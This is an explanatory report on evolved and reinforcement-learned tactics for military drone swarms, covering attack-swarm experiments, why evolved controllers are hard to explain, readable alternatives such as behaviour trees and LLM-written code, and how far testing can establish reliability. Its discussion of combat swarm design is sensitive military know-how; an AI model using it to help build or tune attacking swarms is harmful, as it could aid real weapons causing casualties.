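Reinforcement learning can also produce swarm tactics automatically, and comparing it with evolution requires the same care as comparing evolved tactics with human designs. Behjat and colleagues tried a reinforcement-learning method called A2C on their search mission, and its policies were so much slower that they extended the time limit from 40 minutes to 400. But they had trained A2C on three missions instead of 15, with much less computing time, and they acknowledge that this probably explains the poor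 results.

*Real-Time Policy Optimization for UAV Swarms Based on Evolution Strategies* (2024) makes a more even comparison. Fifty simulated fixed-wing aircraft attack a base that 40 quadcopters defend. The main part of the score is

10 × (defenders shot down) + 60 × (aircraft that hit the base)

and there is a small deduction for surviving aircraft that end far from the base. Hitting the base once is therefore worth as much as shooting down six defenders.

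The researchers trained one attacking swarm with evolution strategies, which Fan and colleagues had used for a similar attack, and another with REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning. With ten simulated battles per update, the REINFORCE swarm's score leveled off below 100 points, while the evolved swarm reached more than 650. The evolved swarm passed 1,000 when it was trained with 200 battles per update.

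The structure of the mission helps explain the gap. The aircraft fly for some time before they meet an enemy, and they receive almost no reward until then. REINFORCE has to link a hit to the decisions that led to it, out of many thousands of small ones made much earlier, while evolution strategies need only the final score.

The result does not extend to reinforcement learning in general. REINFORCE dates from 1992, and researchers have since developed many stronger methods. According to the 2024 paper, the failure of REINFORCE does not mean that reinforcement learning cannot work. The defenders followed hand-written policies, but the experiment was not a test of evolved tactics against human ones, because the two sides had different aircraft, numbers and aims, and only the attackers could adapt.

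In air combat, the leading public results against human pilots now come from reinforcement learning. In August 2020, a program trained this way beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated gunfights, in a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program had perfect information about the pilot's position, which no real aircraft would have. In 2023, programs built with machine learning flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA announced the flights in 2024 but did not say who won. No evolved controller has a comparable public record in a real fighter.

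These contests involved one aircraft on each side, so they do not show which method is better for a swarm. The choice may matter less than it seems, because researchers increasingly combine the two methods, as Li and colleagues did for two-against-two missile battles.

A larger contest between people and a machine is due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so it has no results yet. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that US service members, government civilians and defence contractors will play wargames involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups.

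Its AI comes from the company Strategy Robot. The Marine Corps announcement describes the method as strategic reasoning and computational game theory, which generally means calculating plans that still work when the opponent responds well. It does not mention genetic algorithms. Unless the company has used them without saying so, even a decisive win for the AI would not be evidence that evolved tactics beat human ones.

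## Why designers often cannot explain an evolved tactic

Calling an evolved tactic unexplained can mean any of four things. The designers may not know what rule each vehicle follows, what the group will do when every vehicle follows it, why that behaviour wins, or why the evolutionary run ended with this tactic instead of another. They may be able to answer one of these questions completely and another not at all.

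Ilachinski's table of settings gives the whole rule behind his pincer, and running the simulation shows what the force will do. One plausible reason the pincer wins is that defenders who move to meet one group leave the way open for the other, though the bred force's longer reach must also have helped. It is even harder to explain why the run ended with a pincer, because the table gives the settings of the final force but not those of its ancestors.

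Evolved swarms have more steps between the genome and the score than most evolved designs do. *Environment induced emergence of collective behaviour in evolving swarms with limited sensing* (van Diggelen, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes four: the genome sets the controller, the controller governs each robot's behaviour, the robots together produce a group behaviour, and the group behaviour earns the score. An explanation can fail at any of these steps.

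### Selection keeps scores, not reasons

An engineer who changes a design can usually write down the reason, whereas an evolutionary program keeps a genome because it scored well. In the worked example of the depot drones, a mutation lowered a child's intruder weight from 0.8 to 0.6. Suppose the child then survives more raids than its parents did. The program stores the new weights and score but not the reason for the improvement, which might be that the drones now give up a chase sooner and return to the ring in time for the next intruder.

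Somebody could work that out afterwards, but it would take a new investigation, and there may be nothing to find. The child may have had a lucky set of raids. A useless change can also survive for many generations because it sits in the same genome as a useful one.

The result of a run also depends partly on chance. Quinn, Smith and colleagues (2002), in *Evolving Formation Movement for a Homogeneous Multi-Robot System*, ran an evolutionary search ten times for a team of three robots that had to travel together. They stopped four runs early because they looked unpromising. The other six all produced successful teams, but the teams behaved in significantly different ways. The explanation for why a run produced one of these solutions and not another may be little more than a list of random starting genomes and mutations.

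### Parts that work only in combination

Engineers usually keep a complicated design understandable by breaking it into parts that people can understand one at a time, restricting how the parts affect one another, and repeating this at higher levels (Thompson, 1997, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*). Evolution doesn't need to do any of this, because the fitness function scores only the whole system. A single part of an evolved system may therefore have no function of its own for a designer to identify.

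This is probably why Douglas and colleagues could reuse whole small teams of defenders but not single genes. Van Diggelen, De Carlo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of specialized Collective Behaviors in Evolving Heterogeneous Swarms*, found the same dependence between halves of a swarm. They gave ten simulated robots one neural network and ten robots another, and evolved both using a single score for all 20. The two groups developed distinct behaviours, and the swarm's success depended on how they interacted, so an analyst who studied either group alone would have missed part of what it contributed.

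### Weights without labels

Each weight in the depot policy has a name because a person wrote the formula that uses it. A weight in a neural network, which has no such name, sets how strongly one artificial neuron affects another, and its effect on the robot depends on all the other weights that the signal passes through.

The 2022 robots had to move to where an environmental signal, such as light, was strongest. Each network took nine sensor readings, passed them through two layers of nine neurons, and produced a speed and a turn. The researchers set the 162 weights leading into those two layers at random and never changed them. Only the last 18 weights evolved. Each of these multiplies the output of a neuron that already mixes all nine readings in random proportions, so no single weight can represent something like "attraction to neighbours".

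A smaller invented network shows how misleading individual weights can be. It has two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, and two neurons:

*h*₁ = 0.6*a* + 0.5*b*

*h*₂ = 0.9*a* + 0.2*b*

turn = 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂

Multiplying this out gives turn = 1.1*b*. The robot ignores reading *a*, although *a* has the larger weight in both neurons. In many networks, a neuron also outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. If that happens to *h*₂ but not to *h*₁, the formula becomes turn = 1.8*a* + 1.5*b*, and the robot responds to *a*. These effects are easy to work out for two neurons, but nobody can work them out by eye for the network of more than 70,000 weights that Fan and colleagues evolved for their attacking aircraft.

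### Thompson's circuit

An evolved design can also depend on things the designer never thought about. The classic example comes from electronics. In the 1990s Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit on a chip that software can rewire. The chip is a grid of cells, each of which performs a simple logical operation and passes signals to its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, and an 1,800-bit genome specified what each cell did and how it was connected.

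The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson did not provide one, and many people thought the task couldn't be done without it. Each cell reacts within about five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, or about 200,000 times longer.

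The genetic algorithm kept 50 genomes and ran for 5,000 generations. It loaded every genome onto the real chip, played ten half-second tones in random order, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two pitches. The run took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever it received. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input. Around generation 2,550, the output took shapes that Thompson says would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The last stray errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

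To find out how the final circuit worked, Thompson first traced the wiring and discarded everything with no path to the output, which left about half of it. He then fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and found that only 32 mattered. Some of those 32 had been discarded in the tracing. Fixing the output of one such cell ruined the circuit's performance, even though that output went nowhere. Thompson suggested that these cells might act through the chip's power supply or through electromagnetic effects on their neighbours.

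Other cells each had an effect too small for Thompson's automatic test to detect, but after the program had held them all constant, one after another, the circuit was noticeably worse. Thompson had to check these cells himself, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time.

The circuit also depended on its surroundings. It worked perfectly over the range of about ten degrees in which it had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to flicker. Moving the winning design to another part of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, although a different genome in the final population worked almost perfectly there. The fitness function gave no credit for working in a second location, so selection did not weed out designs that relied on the first.

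Two years later, Thompson and Layzell explained much of this in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999). The puzzling cells lay beside or along connections where signal timing was critical, so interfering with them changed the delays. Thompson and Layzell could also explain in detail how the later stages of the circuit produced a steady output.

Thompson and Layzell could not explain how the circuit measured time. It went completely quiet during the high part of each wave, yet within 200 billionths of a second of the high part ending, its behaviour depended on how long that part had lasted. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced this. They guessed that some unintended store of charge in the chip slowly filled or drained, but they could not confirm it.

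They also traced the evolutionary run back to the first circuit that responded to pitch at all. Its parent did not respond, yet the two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The decisive mutation had changed something that a logic diagram does not show.

Despite this gap, Thompson and Layzell could assess whether the circuit might suddenly go wrong after working for months. They thought this highly unlikely, because the high part of every wave returned the circuit to the same stable state.

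Evolved circuits are often hard to explain even when they work as intended. Bird and Layzell's most famous circuit picked up radio emissions from nearby computers, but Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that they also had trouble explaining the circuits that generated a signal properly.

Evolved tactics can also exploit incidental features of a simulation. In Gang Warfare, the red gang finally won by sweeping along the walls. Ewert and colleagues trace the wall-following to a single flat response curve, which gave every red agent the same sideways push regardless of the agent's strength. The sweep depends on the playground having walls, even though it looks like a planned envelopment, so the same curves would have to produce some other movement over open ground.

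### Six graphs and an orbiting attack

The blue gang's first tactic is a useful test case because its rule is easy to read. Ewert and colleagues published the entire control policy, which uses no neural network, as six small graphs. Three set how strongly a blue agent moves toward or away from the nearest enemy.

| What the agent senses | Effect on movement toward the enemy |
|---|---|
| Distance to the enemy | Retreat, unless the enemy is far away |
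| Its own strength | The stronger the agent, the more it advances |
| The enemy's strength | The stronger the enemy, the more the agent retreats |

The other three graphs use the same readings to set movement at right angles to the enemy. Three heights define the curve on each graph, so the policy consists of 18 evolved numbers. Van Diggelen, Luo and colleagues also evolved 18 numbers, but in this policy each number has a plain meaning.

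Some simple arithmetic shows how curves of this shape can make strong blues kill weak reds and circle strong ones while the weak blues hang back. With invented heights, the pull toward the enemy might be

pull = 0.6 × (*d* − 1) + 0.8*s* − 0.4*e*

where *d* is the distance to the enemy, *s* is the agent's own strength and *e* is the enemy's. A positive pull means advance and a negative one means retreat. The playground is 2 units wide.

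When a blue and a red both have a strength of 1, the pull is positive at long range, falls to zero at a distance of 0.33, and is negative any closer. The blue therefore moves in to 0.33 and stays there. If the other three curves also push it sideways, it circles. When the red's strength is only 0.2, the pull is positive at every distance, so the blue runs straight into the red and kills it. A blue with a strength of 0.2 facing a red with a strength of 1 retreats until it is 1.4 units away, most of the way across the playground.

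So a careful reader of the graphs might have predicted that one blue would circle one stationary red. The whole attack would have been harder to predict, because the reds were moving and the nearest one kept changing as they moved and died. Each kill also weakened the killer, which changed its response to the next enemy. The six graphs include nothing about other blues, because no blue could sense another. The strong blues looked as if they were shielding the weak ones, but the gang divided because strong and weak agents reacted differently to the same enemies.

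Ewert and colleagues watched the game and then used the curves to explain what they had seen. They compare the circling blues to satellites, which are pulled toward the earth while also moving sideways. They describe the behaviours of their evolved swarms as often unexpected but reasonable on reflection. Designers who can read a rule may therefore still be unable to predict what a group will do with it. But a tactic that surprises them may have a good explanation, which they may find quickly once they know what needs explaining.

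*Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* argues that debates about whether a system counts as a swarm must consider what the observer already knows. Surprise also depends on what the observer knows, so the orbiting attack would not surprise anyone who had seen it before. The timing mechanism in Thompson's circuit is opaque in a stronger sense, because two specialists studied it at length with good equipment and still couldn't identify it.

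An explanation formed after watching a tactic can also be wrong. The rabbits seemed to be running for their hole, but they were running toward the foxes behind it. A better check is to change something and see whether the explanation still holds.

### Taking a team apart

The experiments of Quinn and colleagues show that people can analyse how at least some evolved robots work. Inman Harvey, whose theory guided Thompson's choice of mutation rate, was too pessimistic about this. According to Discover magazine, he held that people can't analyse how evolved robots work.

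The three robots were each about 17 centimetres wide and all ran the same evolved neural network. They had to move a metre from their starting point as a group without colliding or losing contact. They could not send one another messages, and each had only four infrared sensors. A sensor could pick up its own beam reflected off a nearby robot or a beam from another robot, but the robot could not tell these apart. The network evolved in simulation, and the final version succeeded in all 100 trials on real robots.

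The three robots travelled in a line. The front one drove in reverse, facing the middle one, and the other two drove forwards. An observer would probably have called the front robot the leader. Quinn and colleagues removed, turned and moved the robots to test what each one contributed.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the rear robot | The other two stay facing each other but stop travelling |
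| Put it back | The team moves off again |
| Remove the front robot | The middle robot turns round, and the remaining two face each other and stop travelling |
| Turn the middle robot round | The team travels the other way, and the front and rear robots swap roles |
| Move the rear robot to the other end of the line | The team travels the other way, and each robot takes the role that fits its new position |

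The experiments showed that the rear robot kept the team moving, because the middle robot advanced only while its back sensors detected something behind it. They also showed that a robot's role came from its place in the line. Turning the middle robot round made the other two swap roles, which would not have happened if each robot had stored its role in its network.

The researchers could also explain how identical robots came to have different roles. Each robot drives in small clockwise circles when it senses nothing, turns toward anything its front sensors detect, and circles more tightly if only its back sensors detect something. Eventually, two robots meet face to face, and each keeps turning toward the other. The third then moves toward the back of one of them, and its arrival starts the line moving.

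This is a good account of what the team does and why it works, but it leaves the neural network largely unexplained. Quinn and colleagues mention that the network relies heavily on short-lived internal states, but do not present the analysis behind this. They also say that describing each robot's contribution more precisely would require a detailed study of how the two robots facing each other interact. They analysed only one of their six successful teams.

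Combat swarms will be harder to analyze. In simulation, an analyst can delete or turn a drone as easily as Quinn and colleagues could pick up a robot, but a swarm of 50 has 1,225 pairs to remove, and each removal would also change what the enemy does.

### Is evolution really to blame?

Swarms also surprise people when their rules are written by hand rather than evolved. Gravagne and Marks (2007), in *Emergent Behaviors of Protector, Refugee, and Aggressor Swarms*, studied the protector-and-aggressor puzzle and similar rules, and note that such a swarm's behaviour is often difficult or impossible to predict from the rules alone. In a demonstration on the web page *Emergent Behaviors of Bonabeau Swarms*, the agents line up and drift across the field at a constant speed.

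Real robots present the same difficulty. Vega, Zhu and colleagues (2024) write in *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* that swarms have yet to be useful for real-world problems, largely because their behaviour is difficult to create and control.

Still, a hand-written rule has the advantage that its author had a purpose for each part. If the depot drones collide, the engineer can examine why the term meant to keep them apart failed. An evolved policy has no stated purpose beyond the fitness function. But hand-written rules can lose this advantage when they are tuned. An engineer who tries 500 sets of weights and keeps the best one knows what each weight is for, but chose 0.6 over 0.7 only because it scored better, which is also how a genetic algorithm selects values.

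Reinforcement learning has the same problem. The 70,000 weights in Fan and colleagues' network would be no easier to interpret if reinforcement learning had set them. Some reinforcement learning methods also train a second network to estimate how promising each situation is. This gives an analyst something else to inspect, but the second network is as hard to interpret as the first.

A more general objection is that people often can't explain their own skills. Most cyclists can't say how they keep a bicycle upright, and an experienced pilot may not be able to say why they made a turn. On this view, it is unfair to demand a fuller explanation of an evolved tactic than of a human commander's decisions.

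The comparison is fair for split-second skill but works less well for plans. A commander who sends half a force around a flank can usually say what the move is for and what would make them call it off. That explanation may be incomplete, or partly invented after the decision, but other people can question it before the battle. An evolved policy comes with no such explanation unless someone works one out. However, an analyst can test the policy in ways no commander would submit to, by running it through the same battle 1,000 times, changing one sensor reading, and seeing exactly what changes.

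### What comes from evolution, the network and the swarm

The cases above suggest that the difficulty of predicting what a group will do comes mainly from the swarm. The difficulty remains when people write the rules themselves and when the rules are as readable as the blue gang's six graphs.

The rule is hard to read mainly because of how the designer chose to represent it. Automatic searches guided by a score produced both the blue gang's 18 curve heights and the 18 evolved network weights. A person can interpret the heights one by one, but not the weights.

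The reasons for a tactic are missing because it evolved. Evolution also doesn't have to build from separable parts, and it can exploit any feature of the test that raises the score. Thompson's circuit shows that the result can be hard to explain even without a swarm, and even though Thompson knew the function of every bit in the genome. Other automatic searches, including reinforcement learning, largely share these faults, so replacing the genetic algorithm with one of them would not help much.

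A swarm of drones with evolved neural networks has all three problems. The representation is the easiest to change, because a designer can evolve something more readable than a neural network while keeping the swarm and the automatic search.

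## Methods for making evolved tactics understandable

Designers can make an evolved tactic easier to understand by evolving the control policy in a form that people can read, such as a behaviour tree, or by evolving an opaque policy and then looking for a simpler description of what it does.

### How a behaviour tree evolves

A drone works through its behaviour tree several times a second, checking conditions and choosing an action. This invented tree would suit one of the depot drones:

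```
Selector
 ├─ Sequence: intruder in view? → depot within 200 m? → chase intruder
 ├─ Sequence: another drone within 20 m? → move away from it
 └─ Move toward depot
```

A sequence runs its steps from left to right and stops at the first one that fails, so the drone chases an intruder only if it can see one and is still near the depot. A selector tries its branches from top to bottom and stops at the first one that doesn't fail. A drone with no intruder in view and no close neighbour therefore flies toward the depot.

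A careful reader can find a fault in this tree without running a simulation. The branch for chasing comes before the branch for keeping drones apart, so two drones that chase the same intruder may collide. Swapping the first two branches would fix that.

Evolution swaps and alters the branches of behaviour trees, as it does with other program trees. Each branch is itself a working behaviour tree, so it fits wherever evolution places it.

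### Nine robots and a frisbee

In *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (2019), Jones, Winfield and colleagues evolved behaviour trees on board nine small wheeled robots. The robots had to push a blue frisbee toward one end of a 2 by 1.5 metre arena. The score was the frisbee's average speed in the right direction, as a fraction of the robots' top speed.

Each robot carried a computer that could simulate the whole swarm. The computer bred its own population of 256 trees, scored them in simulated one-minute trials, and broadcast its best tree after each generation so that the other robots could adopt it. Every two minutes, the robot loaded its current best tree and used it to drive. A run lasted 16 minutes, and the 20 runs took 3.9 million simulations in all.

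Jones and colleagues chose one tree to study closely. It came from the run with the highest simulated score, and seven of the nine robots were using it at the end. It had 134 nodes (conditions, actions and branching points), too many to understand at a glance.

Much of an evolved tree can be useless. Suppose crossover leaves a depot drone with a sequence that checks for an intruder and then checks that there is no intruder. One of the two checks always fails, so the drone never reaches the steps after them. Selection does not remove those steps, because the tree scores the same with or without them. Later crossovers can add more, and this growth is called bloat.

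Jones and colleagues limited bloat by cutting a tree's score when less than half the memory remained free. With 30% free, for example, the program multiplied the score by 0.6. After the run, another program shortened the trees using rules that preserve their behaviour, such as deleting everything in a sequence after a step that is certain to fail. This reduced the 134 nodes to nine. To check the shortening program, the researchers ran simulated swarms for a minute each with the long and short versions of a tree and looked for any difference in positions, sensor readings or motor commands, which would have revealed a mistake.

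Deleting every branch that never ran during testing would be simpler but riskier. A depot drone might have a branch for losing radio contact, which would never run in 1,000 simulated raids with working radios. Deleting it would leave the score unchanged but remove the drone's only response to jamming.

The nine-node tree makes a robot circle anticlockwise until its camera picks up the frisbee, then turn toward it. Once the frisbee is straight ahead, a second rule takes over and combines readings from the camera, the compass and the obstacle sensors. Its meaning was not obvious even to Jones and colleagues, who worked out that the compass reading dominates the sum, so a robot facing the right way drives forward and pushes, while one facing the wrong way turns on the spot or stops.

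The tree was readable, but reading it did not show the researchers how the robots would behave as a group. They discovered the cooperation by simulating one robot and then two. A single robot often ended up pushing the frisbee in a circle, but two robots side by side kept each other on course, partly because of a collision-avoidance routine that the researchers had written by hand and given to every robot.

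Understanding the tree let the researchers improve it. They adjusted four numbers by hand to make a single robot push more reliably, which raised its score from 0.039 to 0.12. The whole swarm's score rose from 0.27 to 0.30, though only in simulation. A program could have tuned the same four numbers without understanding them, so the improvement is modest evidence that readability is useful.

### Other readable forms

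A state machine is another common choice. A drone is always in one state, such as "patrol" or "chase", and switches to another when a condition is met, such as losing sight of the intruder. AutoMoDe, the Brussels design system, assembled its robots' state machines from ready-made modules. Jones and colleagues note that any state machine can be rewritten as a behaviour tree. The tree is easier to breed, because a piece cut from a state machine may include switches to states outside that piece.

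Fuzzy rules, like those in the air-combat program ALPHA, read almost like advice to a pilot, such as "if an enemy is close, be very defensive." But several rules usually apply at once to different degrees, so a reader who understands each rule may still have to do arithmetic to predict what the aircraft will do.

A policy can also be so small that there is little to explain. In a PhD thesis, Gauci used automatic search to find robot controllers that need no memory and do no arithmetic. The robots' sensors have only a few possible readings, and each reading leads directly to an action. For example, if a robot has one sensor that detects only whether another robot is ahead, its whole policy could be two pairs of wheel speeds, one for each reading. Gauci mainly wanted to make swarms of very small robots possible, but such a policy is also easy to write down. However, the behavior of a hundred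 robots following it may be no easier to predict.

### Policies written by language models

Language models can also supply the mutations in an evolutionary search, as they did in AlphaEvolve and the Core War experiments. Recent studies have used this method to evolve control policies written as code. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting programs as compact, readable and open to inspection, modification and formal verification by people. *GenSwarm* (2025) uses language models to write control code for groups of robots.

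Language models tend to write code that is easier to understand than the results of random mutation, because they use familiar patterns, meaningful names and comments. The ChatGPT heuristic that Douglas and colleagues used, which sends a drone 70% of the way toward an attacker, takes one sentence to describe. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) adds visual feedback, showing the model how a policy behaves before asking it for changes. According to the paper, people can trace how the policy was designed. That would help with a basic problem of evolved tactics, which is that they are selected by score, with no record of why they work.

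However, a reason written by a language model is a guess until somebody tests it. Suppose the model adds a function called "return to ring" to the depot policy, with a comment saying that it stops intruders from luring drones away. The new policy scores better, but only because drones that turn back early collide less often. The comment is clear and convincing, but it gives the wrong reason for the improvement. A designer could find this out by removing the function and checking whether drones are lured away more often.

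The main results of both control studies are about performance. Readable code is a good start, but it would take a separate experiment to show that readers can predict what the code will do.

### Turning a neural network into rules

Hauert, Zufferey and Floreano (2009), in *Reverse-engineering of Artificially Evolved Controllers for Swarms of Robots*, evolved an opaque policy and then explained it. Their swarm of 20 simulated fixed-wing aircraft had to relay radio messages between a base and a person somewhere on the ground. An evolved neural network steered each aircraft using its compass heading and the number of radio links separating it from the base and from the person.

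The evolved swarm formed a chain that stretched out from the base and swept from west to east until it found the person. Hauert and colleagues studied the flights and extracted five simple behaviours. The first explains how an aircraft that is always turning in the same direction can still get anywhere. It turns tightly while it is heading away from its goal and widely while it is heading toward it, so its loops drift toward the goal at a speed of

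drift = 2*v*(*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (π(*r*₁ + *r*₂))

where *v* is its flying speed, *r*₁ is the radius of the tight turn and *r*₂ is the radius of the wide one. At 10 metres per second, with radii of 16 and 25 metres, it drifts at about 1.4 metres per second. If the radii are equal, it circles on the spot.

The other behaviours determine the direction of drift. An aircraft with a radio connection to the base moves outward, and one that has lost the connection turns back. Because the loops have different sizes in these two cases, the whole chain also moves sideways, which produces the sweep. An aircraft connected to both the base and the person circles as tightly as it can.

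Hauert and colleagues then wrote a new controller based on these behaviours, without intending to copy the evolved one exactly. The evolved chain swung around the base like the hand of a clock, while the new one moved sideways in parallel. They also tested the new controller on a different mission, in which a row of radio beacons along a road served as the base. It found everyone in a search area of 500 by 500 metres, and the median chance that a message got through was 81%. They do not report the neural network's results on that mission, so the study does not show how much performance the translation lost or gained.

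The rules were easier to adapt, though. Evolved controllers often fail when the mission changes even slightly, and breeding new ones takes time. With the rules, Hauert and colleagues could use a formula to calculate suitable turning radii for five search areas.

### Recovering a policy from its movements

A program can also do the reverse-engineering. *Automatic Extraction of Understandable Controllers from Video Observations of Swarm behaviors* (Alharthi, Abdallah and Hauert, 2022) used an evolutionary algorithm to find behaviour trees that reproduce the recorded movements of simulated swarms of 20 agents. The fitness function compared eight measurements of the original and copied swarms, such as how far the agents spread out and how close each one stayed to its nearest neighbour.

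The researchers generated 100 random trees, each with three components chosen from nine types, such as "move toward neighbours" or "move north-east". The method recovered 75 of the 100 trees exactly from the movements alone, and got at least one component right in each of the others. With six components per tree, it recovered 43 of 100.

The test was easier than explaining an evolved combat swarm would be. Three components of nine types make at most 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 trees, while a search with 50 candidates over 30 generations scores up to 1,500, so a program could have tried every possible tree in less time. The method also started with the same nine components that the original trees used, whereas a neural network's behaviour might not fit any combination of them.

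The original tree included random motion in 37 cases, and the method failed to recover it in 22 of them. In 18 of those 22, it substituted a rule for keeping away from neighbours. Alharthi and colleagues explain that combining such a rule with one that draws agents together pushes the agents back and forth, so they appear to move at random.

The copy and the original can therefore look alike for different reasons, and they may behave differently when conditions change. Testing a single agent would distinguish random movement from a rule for avoiding neighbours, because an agent that moves at random will keep doing so when it is alone, but the rule will have no effect. Similarly, a tree that reproduces the depot drones' movements in 1,000 raids from the north may incorrectly predict what they would do in a raid from the south.

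An enemy could use the same method. Alharthi and colleagues suggest that extracting rules from video could help people study and control swarms designed by others. A swarm that is easy to explain from its movements may also be easy to counter.

### What readability costs

Readable policies sometimes perform worse. Guo and colleagues found that their evolved code earned a lower average reward than neural networks, though they report that it did better on safety measures. Gauci accepts some loss of performance in exchange for simplicity. However, *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* reports results comparable to those of PPO, a strong reinforcement learning method, on two standard control tasks.

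Pruning a tree with rules that preserve its behaviour does not reduce its performance. In the Brussels experiments, the readable module-based programs even did better than the evolved neural networks on real robots, despite scoring lower in simulation. A comparison made only in simulation can exaggerate how much performance is lost to readability, because a more flexible policy has more ways to exploit the simulator.

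None of these comparisons involves an evolved combat swarm. To measure how much performance such a swarm loses by using a behaviour tree instead of a neural network, a designer could evolve both for the same drones, with the same computing time, and test them against opponents not used during evolution.

### What operators ask about

A behaviour tree describes one drone, but people who work with swarms mostly ask about the group. *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)* (Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn, 2023) reports a survey of 26 swarm experts about a drone swarm searching for hurricane survivors. The experts explained why the swarm might have stopped suddenly or missed some casualties, and listed the questions they would ask to find out. Agreement between the drones came up most often, with 24 mentions in the explanations and 18 in the questions. For example, one expert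 asked how many robots had detected the casualties. The swarm's design, which includes the drones' rules, came up only five times in the explanations and six in the questions.

This was a survey of what experts would want, so it does not show that answering their questions would help anyone. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) warns that detailed explanations of what several drones are doing tend to overload people and make the situation harder to understand. In the study, novice and expert operators watched videos of drone missions with explanations on screen. In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began tracking it. The interface accurately reported that the drone had classified the object as a person, so the explanation repeated the drone's error.

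Predictions may be more useful than reasons during a mission. In *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance* (2024), 60 people directed a swarm that delivered packages. They did significantly better when the system also predicted the mission's chances of success, with no significant change in workload. But in their master's thesis, *Explainable Alerts for Drone Swarm-based Search and Rescue* (2023), Andersen and Michaelsen raise the concern that trusting the AI too much can erode operators' own expertise.

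### Can people check a readable policy?

Whoever approves a swarm before a mission has a harder job than an operator, because they must judge everything the policy might do. Alan Winfield, one of the researchers behind the frisbee experiment, says in Robohub's *robots can now learn to swarm on the go* that the system's "decision making process is understandable by humans", but the people who explained the frisbee tree were the specialists who had built the system.

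Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested on other people the similar claim that rules written in signal temporal logic are interpretable. This logic is a precise language for stating what a robot must do over time. A rule for the depot might be that at least three drones must stay within 300 metres of it at every moment of the first ten minutes. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described such rules as interpretable, but none had tested whether anyone apart from the authors could interpret them.

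In their own experiment, 62 participants, some of whom knew formal logic, each judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants saw the starting positions and a set of rules for blue, and had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some of those plans could lose, or whether no plan could obey the rules.

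On average, participants got 45% right, compared with 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. They did worst when the rules allowed blue to lose, where they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone could make the same mistake with the depot rule by picturing three drones spaced evenly around the depot and not noticing that the rule would also allow all three to hover on the north side.

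Participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. The format made no significant difference to their scores, although they preferred the text. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

These rules limit a robot's plans, whereas a behaviour tree directly selects the robot's actions, so the 45% figure does not apply to evolved trees. The participants also had little practice and nothing serious at stake. But the game was much simpler than a battle between swarms, where the enemy moves and the outcome depends on many drones at once.

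Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up experiment, reported in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, to try to make people think harder. They recruited 55 participants for a similar game and asked some of them to draw example routes before answering. These participants had to draw three winning routes to answer that the rules guaranteed a win, or one losing route to answer that the rules allowed a loss. For one group, the software also rejected any route that broke the rules.

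Participants who drew routes took about twice as long as those who didn't, but were not significantly more accurate. Average accuracy was 66% for those who drew without the software check, 67% for those who drew with it and 62% for those who drew nothing. This version had only two possible answers, so guessing would have given 50%, and the scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 45%. The averages exclude eight people who gave up.

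Drawing routes could even support a wrong answer. When the rules allowed a loss, participants who answered incorrectly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. They had correctly found some ways to win, but this did not rule out a losing route.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for unusual cases and show them to people. For the depot rule, a program might display the three drones bunched in the north while an intruder arrives from the south. A reviewer would then only have to recognise the problem, which is much easier than imagining it.

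## What testing can and cannot show about an evolved swarm

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. They trusted it because they had seen it work in many patients. A designer who cannot explain an evolved tactic might hope to trust it in the same way, by running it thousands of times and counting the failures.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the five depot drones protect the depot in *n* test raids without a failure. If their true chance of losing any one raid is *p*, and the raids are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5% is hard to square with the record. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives an upper bound of about

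*p* = 3/*n*

This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 100 clean raids, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean raids. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting the same claim would take about 47,000 raids.

The raids have to be new. Raids from the evolutionary run don't count, because the program selected the winning genome for doing well in them. If the designer changes the policy after a failure, the count goes back to zero, since the earlier raids tested a different policy.

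A program that always responds to the same readings in the same way can still have a failure rate, because nobody knows in advance which readings it will get. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly argues that it makes sense to treat design faults as a matter of probability, because software failures often depend on specific conditions that are difficult to observe.

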